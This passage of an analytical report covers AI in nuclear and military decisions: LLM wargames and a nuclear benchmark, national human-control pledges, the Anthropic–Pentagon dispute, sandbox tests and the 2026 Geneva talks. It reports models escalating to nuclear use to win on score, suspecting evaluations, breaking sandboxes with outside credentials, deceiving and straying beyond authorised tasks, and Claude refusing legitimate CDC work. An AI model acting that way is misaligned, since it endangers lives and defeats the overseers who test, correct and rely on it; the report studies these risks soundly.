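Some of the models' reasoning suggests that they were playing for the score. Before one of its largest attacks, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing "on the only victory metric (territory)". A president in a real crisis has no such metric, and a model that can tell it is in a game has little reason to treat imaginary cities as real. With real lives at stake, it might behave better, or it might behave worse if its developers had trained it to look restrained in tests.

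Payne's instructions also encouraged escalation. Payne told the models in one scenario that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and in another that survival required "decisive nuclear action". A third scenario mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that the leader must consider every option. Payne also gave one of the two leaders an unpredictable character with a high tolerance for risk.

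Payne replies that all three models had the same instructions, played both countries and still behaved differently. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it does not show that any of them would resort to nuclear weapons so often with neutral instructions and scoring that counted deaths.

Twenty-one games is also a very small sample, but the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Excluding the game it played against itself, GPT-5.2 reached 450 or more in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. A bigger problem is that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, and two of them threatened the country or its government with destruction. But the contest over minerals had a deadline and no such threat,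 and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both its games there against other models.

Developers have since replaced all three models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The general finding, that a model's restraint in one kind of crisis is weak evidence of how it will behave in another, should hold for longer.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by asking separate questions instead of running a contest. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation in a crisis. In those, a model had to recommend one of five actions to a named country: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

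The researchers varied the country and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 versions of the questions. They asked each of eight American and Chinese models every version five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 per cent, but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

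The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent. An official who asked such a model for advice only once couldn't tell that asking again might produce the opposite answer. Consistency isn't enough either, because Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions.

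The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than added pressure did. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2, but made no clear difference for most of the other models.

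GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and it looks far more dangerous in Payne's. Part of the difference arises because each game in Payne's study gave the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, so it contained about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring and from opponents who retaliated.

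One weakness of the benchmark is that its list of options did not include a private message, a call to an ally or a request for more information, all of which a real adviser could suggest. When the researchers reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. They proposed alternatives, most of which combined the listed options or added conditions to them.

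Neither study compared the models with people, so neither can show that the models are more warlike than the officials they might advise. The closest comparison is *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which gave the same simulated US–China crisis to national-security experts and to language models. Payne says it showed that the models were significantly more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models *can* be more aggressive and that the models' answers shifted with changes to the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options and the models are now several generations old, so we don't know whether a current model would recommend using nuclear weapons more often than a human adviser. Giving experts the benchmark's scenarios would be a fairly easy way to find out.

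### The rule that people decide

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues oppose it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects the statements, which differ in how much they cover:

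| State | Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2022, repeated in May 2026) | Advice and information, as well as launch |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022, jointly with the United States) | Advice and information, as well as launch |
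| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) | The decision |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role (2026) | Unclear |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons remain under human control (2026) | The decision |
| Pakistan | Support for meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use | The decision |

Pakistan has also endorsed a 2024 summit document that uses the broader American, British and French wording. American law is narrower than American policy. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The declaration covers carrying out the decision but does not mention the information the president uses to make it.

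The statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 matters most politically, because it commits two rivals to the same principle. However, it is short and has no provision for checking compliance. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Russia objects to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also finds it unclear what states mean by these terms.

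Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its own account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China referred to AI in general, which it said the two countries should keep "always under human control". Trump also spoke against global rules on AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

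Bessent's version applies to all military decisions, not only nuclear ones as in the 2024 statement, but it demands less because "involved" is a weaker word than "control". An officer who forwards a computer's assessment without reading it is still involved. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as speaking of military decisions that "SI", or superintelligence, makes, which, taken literally, would leave the decision to the machine. It would be unfair to read an interview remark like a treaty, but there is no written text of the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

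The rule is still worth having. It forbids the most dangerous arrangement, requires the states that accept it to give up very little, and gives officers a reason to object if someone proposes to break it. The main difficulty is verification, because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from outside whether software requires a person to approve a launch.

### What a leader sees in the last few minutes

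A leader deciding whether to retaliate sees only a report that an attack is under way, an estimate of its size and a list of possible responses. In 1983, Soviet radars could give leaders at most 15 minutes to decide, and satellites extended that to perhaps 30. Every check by a person uses up some of this time, which is a reason to let software do the checking. An AI system could then shape everything the leader knows about the attack, even though a human still made the decision. Following the *Loss of Control Playbook*'s advice never to give an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons would not prevent this.

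Suppose that a country faces a real nuclear attack once in 1,000 years and a convincing false alarm once every ten. It gets 100 false alarms for each real attack, so an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Now suppose that AI removes nine out of ten false alarms. Ten would remain for each real attack, so an alarm would still be false about 91 per cent of the time. Automation bias could also cancel the gain. If it made leaders ten times as likely to act on each remaining false alarm, they would act on false alarms as often as before.

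Petrov had reasons for doubt that came from outside the satellite system. A modern system might combine satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports into one assessment and show the officer a confidence level of 97 per cent. If that assessment already takes into account the silent radars and the small number of missiles, they no longer give the officer an independent reason to doubt it. If the system has weighted them wrongly, the officer may not find out in time. Combining sources improves the assessment on average, but leaves people with fewer independent ways to notice when it is wrong.

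The list of responses a model gives a president could also include a nuclear threat by chance, since the model may recommend the threat in one run and drop it in the next. People may then treat it as a considered option because it arrived in the same format as the others. In a crisis like those in Payne's study, the model might also give the leader a false assessment that the enemy is bluffing, a mistake Gemini made about GPT-5.2 in two games. A misaligned system could slant the information on purpose, as it could with bombing targets, until launching looked like the only reasonable choice.

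Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, also argues that AI in conventional forces could speed up a war until leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. Garcia presents no new data to support this, but does identify a gap in the national commitments, which mostly concern the nuclear decision and not the pace of the events leading up to it.

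### The argument for automatic retaliation

Some strategists think that taking people out of the launch decision could make nuclear war less likely. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal and the leader could always change their mind. If a machine will retaliate whatever the leader wants, the threat is more believable and the enemy has more reason to back down.

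Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again*, using survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. The results suggest that nuclear threats are more credible when backed by an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them. The danger is part of how the threat works, because a leader who can still withdraw a threat is not committed to carrying it out.

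The Soviet Union built something close to an automatic system in the 1980s. Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shocks in the ground, flashes of light and radiation.
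3. The system checked whether its links to the military command still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a protected bunker.
5. Those officers could fire special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

On this description, Perimeter kept a human in the loop, though the officers would have known little beyond the sensor readings. The best argument for Perimeter is that it reduced the pressure to act on a warning. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his own death can wait to see whether the missiles are real, which would be a great advantage in a false alarm like the one in 1983.

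But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred anyone who did not know about it. North Korea has been more open. Its 2022 nuclear policy law orders an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, although "automatic" may refer to standing orders rather than a machine.

Any such system could also launch by mistake. Suppose that automatic retaliation would cut the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. It would make the country safer only if the yearly chance of a false launch were below 1 in 1,000. To show that with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, the country would have to run the system for about 3,000 years without a false launch. Simulations could replace some of those years, but they would cover only the faults that their designers had thought of. The designers of the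 Soviet satellites had tried to keep out reflected sunlight, but it still caused the false alarm.

Payne's results also give some reason to doubt the credibility argument. After a model escalated to 450 or more, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 18 per cent of the time according to the main text, or 14 per cent (4 cases in 28) according to the appendix. When two copies of Claude played each other, each judged the other highly credible, and they reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn. But the scoring penalised backing down, and the survey experiments at least questioned people rather than models. Neither kind of evidence closely resembles a real leader facing a real automated threat, and a mistake about how that leader would respond could not be undone.

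### Could AI make warnings safer?

AI has more promising uses in warning and maintenance, with no role in launch. SIPRI accepts that AI can improve strategic warning, but also sees new ways for a crisis to escalate by accident. Lin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, sees possible benefits in planning, predicting equipment failures, and keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure, and thinks AI could strengthen human oversight. Lin wants governments to limit their own use of AI because agreements between them would be hard to verify.

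A well-trained system might have recognised sunlight on clouds in 1983. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural events that its satellites could mistake for missiles, and software could learn a great deal from that data. But it would have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to learn from, so its designers could measure how well it rejects false alarms much better than how well it detects an attack.

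After the false alarm, the Soviet Union changed its hardware and software and apparently also used another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. The sun could not dazzle both satellites at once, so the officers had a second source that would not fail for the same reason as the first. AI should also give them such a source if it is to help. A separate program could search only for innocent explanations of an alarm and show its evidence to the officer on duty, with no power to raise or cancel an alarm. An enemy might try to fool the program into explaining away a real attack, so it would suit countries that can safely delay their response.

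Whether a country can safely wait to confirm a warning depends mainly on its weapons. If enough of its missiles would survive a first strike, on submarines for example, its leaders have time to check a warning from a person or a machine before they respond. The Soviet plan to wait for actual explosions would probably have prevented a launch in 1983 even if a less sceptical officer had been on duty. AI could weaken this protection even if it had no part in ordering a launch. Garcia warns that it could reduce countries' confidence that they could still retaliate after a first strike. AI that helped an enemy find submarines and mobile launchers would have that effect, and leaders who expect to lose their weapons have a reason to fire them on the first warning.

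## Anthropic's refusal to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons

Governments made the promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launch. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to use its military contracts to set a limit on AI in conventional weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such a limit, and the dispute led to two court rulings and an argument about who should decide what military AI may do.

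### From a contract term to a blacklist

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, in March 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a further two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

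On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

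In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that frontier models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

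The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The bombing of Iran began a day later, while Claude was still part of the Maven targeting system. Anthropic received its formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

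According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The dispute was therefore about what the contract would permit later, not about Anthropic refusing an order for a particular weapon.

### Two labels and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, challenges under one go to a federal trial court, while challenges under the other go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

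| | Defence supply-chain law (section 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive (as the majority read it) |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Label unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Label lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

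In California, Judge Rita Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Once the Pentagon has deployed a copy of Claude, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin ruled that the label was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

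The appeals court looked at future versions of Claude, which the Pentagon will want and which Anthropic could train to refuse military work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Under Lin's ruling, defence contractors can still use Claude for their other business, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

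The two courts do disagree about free speech. Lin found illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech, whereas the appeals court held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited this conflict on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

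Neither court had to decide whether a frontier model is safe to put in a weapon. Claude's unpredictability came up at a hearing in May, but it counted against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one judge as worrying that "the model is still unpredictable" and another as calling it "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability is a reason to remove Claude from military networks, it is also a reason to remove the models replacing it, and a much better reason to keep any frontier model from controlling weapons.

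### What rival companies agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". As a competitor, he was not a neutral judge, but his remark suggests that OpenAI had negotiated some kind of safeguards. Hegseth's January order applies to every new AI contract, so rivals that have signed since then have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. A company could accept that clause and still add technical limits to its model, but the Pentagon would then worry, as it did with Claude, that the model might refuse requests.

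By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic by September. Some people at the rival companies disagreed with their employers' willingness to replace Anthropic, or at least with its punishment, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

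So far the refusal has mostly changed who supplies the Pentagon. One company's limit has little effect when the customer can buy from three others. It would have more effect if that company were far ahead of its competitors, or if they all insisted on the same limit. The appeals ruling makes a shared limit less likely. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

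### A reason that can expire

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are not good enough to run them. He did not argue that the weapons are wrong, so this objection disappears if the models improve enough, and his offer of joint research would have helped to remove it. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and better models would not remove that objection because they would only make the surveillance more thorough.

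An objection based on reliability is a strong one because an officer can accept it without sharing Anthropic's ethics, and testers can check it. Companies also rarely tell a large customer that their product isn't good enough. Doing so was expensive for Anthropic, though a reputation for caution may win it other customers. The company told Reuters that the Pentagon's blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in lost business (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

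Amodei weakened his argument by never saying how reliable AI would have to be. Without a threshold, the Pentagon can't know what would satisfy Anthropic, and it may suspect that a moral objection lies behind the technical one. Anthropic gave some grounds for this suspicion when it told the California court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

The phrase "fully autonomous" is also unclear. Amodei defined such weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". This definition plainly covers a drone that nobody can call back, but it may not cover a weapon with a human on the loop, such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", also leaves this unclear.

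A refusal on principle would have to rest on an objection that better engineering can't fix. One such objection is that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. A political one appears in PTI's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026), which treats a human in the "kill chain", the series of decisions before a lethal strike, as a protection for democracy. Better engineering wouldn't replace that protection, because perfectly reliable weapons would have obeyed the Moscow plotters in 1991. Amodei came close to the political objection in a January essay that called for red lines against "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

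Making AI more reliable reduces errors and may reduce misalignment, but it makes deliberate misuse easier. A company that objects only to unreliability would therefore drop its limit at about the time when autonomous weapons became most useful to someone planning a coup. A refusal on principle avoids this problem. But if it covers every autonomous weapon, it also rules out the ship's defensive gun, and it would still rule out a new weapon after good evidence showed that it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

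### The Pentagon's case

Voters elect the president and Congress, but not the heads of AI companies, and can remove a government that gets a military decision wrong. Amodei himself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The appeals court likewise said that the president and the secretary must balance the risks in new technology. People who like Anthropic's limits might object to what another company refuses. A supplier with large investments in China, for example, could decline to let its software help defend Taiwan and call that a matter of conscience too.

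A supplier's veto is also dangerous in itself during a war. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions to their two limits at a meeting in December 2025, and had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to get one. A base under attack by a drone swarm can't wait for approval by phone. Requiring such a call also gives Anthropic a part in operational decisions, though Lin found no evidence that it had wanted any other part in them.

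*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done. In the example the government cited repeatedly in California, a commercial version of Claude refused tasks at the CDC, the public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such refusals are tolerable in an office, but in a battle they could get people killed.

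Contract terms can cause trouble even if the software works. In his memo, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But a commander who hears such a question during an operation has to wonder whether the company will object next time.

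These are serious arguments for the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers and avoid any it can't depend on, but they don't show that a company must help build whatever the government wants. Amodei offered to help move the work to another supplier, and the Pentagon found several, so Anthropic's refusal to sell was not a veto.

Anthropic cannot switch off or change a model already in use, so the fear of a shutdown in mid-battle is weaker than it sounds. A future version might refuse more tasks, but the Pentagon tests each version before deploying it and could keep the old one while it looked for an alternative. A buyer can also plan around restrictions it knows about, and Henderson's dissent described Anthropic's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

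The democratic argument is also at least as good a reason for Congress to set the limits as for a defence secretary to set them. "All lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is its own policy, which it can rewrite. If Congress set a limit by statute, commanders would not depend on a company's interpretation of a contract, and every supplier would work under the same rule. Until then, the Pentagon is mostly supervising itself. Bot Mutiny cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. That doesn't mean he plans to put frontier models in weapons, but it is a reason not to rely much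 on the Pentagon's present intentions.

Anthropic's limit was also a fairly weak safeguard. The contract did not permit the Pentagon to use Claude in autonomous weapons, but Anthropic could not technically enforce that limit or see how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic's written warning may matter more than the contract, because negligent entrustment requires a warning sign and AI systems seldom give one themselves.

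### What recent tests say about reliability

Amodei was describing the models of February 2026, and developers have released several generations since. Much of the newer evidence comes from sandboxes, which are closed test environments meant to keep a model away from everything outside them. Anthropic deliberately weakened one to see whether its models would take advantage. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often three of them used files or login credentials from outside:

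| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by more than 90 per cent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the newer model as low. A Pentagon official could fairly cite this as a sign that Amodei's objection is becoming outdated. But such a large drop also shows how much two closely related models can differ, so an armed force that had approved a weapon running one version would have learned little about the next.

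The low figures may also make the newer models look better than they are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model may behave just as well when it doesn't suspect a test, but tests in which it nearly always suspects one can't show whether that is true. Anthropic says that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

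Progress is also uneven. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An armed force in the middle of a war would find it much harder to shelve a system that failed such tests.

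Sandbox tests measure whether a model stays within its permissions when it has a chance to exceed them. This matters for weapons because their limits on area, time and type of target are also permissions. But the tests don't show whether a model can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender, or how it copes when an enemy feeds it false data. Anthropic also designed the scenarios to invite misconduct, so the percentages are not failure rates in combat, and 3.1 per cent does not mean that three armed drones in 100 would leave their assigned area.

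Amodei's claim still holds in a modest form on this evidence, because nobody has shown that a frontier model is reliable enough to choose targets by itself. None of these tests compared such a model with soldiers, so they don't show that it would do worse.

### What a convincing test would need

The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. This is a sensible way to check an assistant. Before letting a model fire a weapon, testers would need to do considerably more:

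- Set the pass mark in advance, for example that the system must attack wrong targets no more often than trained crews do in the same conditions.
- Give the final decision to people who neither built the system nor want to use it.
- Let an opposing team jam it, plant decoys, forge orders and place civilians near its targets.
- Check separately that it obeys an order to stop, including in the middle of an attack.
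- Feed it live data from real operations while it has no control over any weapon, so that it has fewer clues that it is in a test.

If the pass mark were one wrong attack in 10,000 missions, testers would need about 30,000 independent missions without a wrong attack, or about 47,000 with one, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets it. If the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of missions, only the other 4 per cent would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and testers would have to run 750,000 missions to collect 30,000 of those. A computer could simulate that many, but simulations are probably where a model can most easily tell that it is being tested.

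All of this testing would apply to only one version of Claude. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model instead, so the testing would start again with each release. The appeals court held that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That is reasonable for an assistant that summarises intelligence, but a weapon that had passed such a test would have to stay unchanged, perhaps for years, while better models came out. A small program that recognises only enemy radars loses less by going without updates, so it would be much easier to justify than a frontier model.

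## The 2026 Geneva talks on rules for autonomous weapons

Anthropic's limit applied only to Anthropic, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. A treaty could impose the same limit on every armed force whose government joined it. Governments have discussed such a treaty in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which had to choose the next step, ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep drafting but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

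### What the conference decided

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states put off until after the drafting the decision on whether this will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. At that point, any one state can block a binding version.

Supporters of a treaty had asked for much more. In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the two years, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported. Seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft protocol within one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed:

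| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| October proposal | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", partly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
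| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, and much of the bargaining took place in private. But the final wording is public, and it is clearly weaker than the October proposal.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This claim has some merit, because the experts previously had to formulate "elements of an instrument" and now have to write the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

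### What the governments wanted

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, contains most of the main positions. Russia accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. It saw no convincing reason for new bans, arguing that the laws of war already apply and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with them. In November it reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold heard that the head of Russia's delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

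The United States was much more supportive of the experts' work. It praised their definition of an autonomous weapon and their account of human control, and it suggested more meeting days and specialist subgroups. But it wanted them to spend this time on how existing law applies, and at the conference it favoured voluntary norms, according to Jurist.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to doing so. Austria told the September meeting that another round of discussion would not settle the issues that remained after ten years of talks.

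Several military powers stood between these camps. France was willing to negotiate but would accept a weaker mandate if everyone could agree on it. Britain stressed broad support and did not ask for a treaty. China favoured new rules but did not specify whether they should be binding. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Russia and the United States did the most to weaken the text, but few other large military powers were pressing hard for a strong one.

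### How consensus shapes the result

If the 98 states all belong to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its 128 members, enough for a two-thirds majority. But under the consensus rule, the text can be no stronger than the least willing member will accept. With this many members, consensus can fail even if each is unlikely to object. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a sentence, all of them would accept it only 28 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁸).

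The rule also covers procedure. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so delegates met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In 2026, Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of a five-day conference.

States that want a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and write one elsewhere. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. But its resolutions are not binding, and a treaty written without Russia and the United States would not bind them. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, which made a threat to leave less credible.

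A treaty joined only by willing countries could still protect civilians wherever its members fight. It would do less to reduce catastrophic risk, because the countries with the largest arsenals and the most capable AI would probably not join. Requiring consensus keeps those countries in the talks, but it also lets them limit what any agreement requires of them.

### What the draft text would require

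The experts' report of 4 September, produced over 30 days of formal meetings in three years, is the starting point for the new instrument. It covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The ICRC's definition is similar but doesn't mention deaths.

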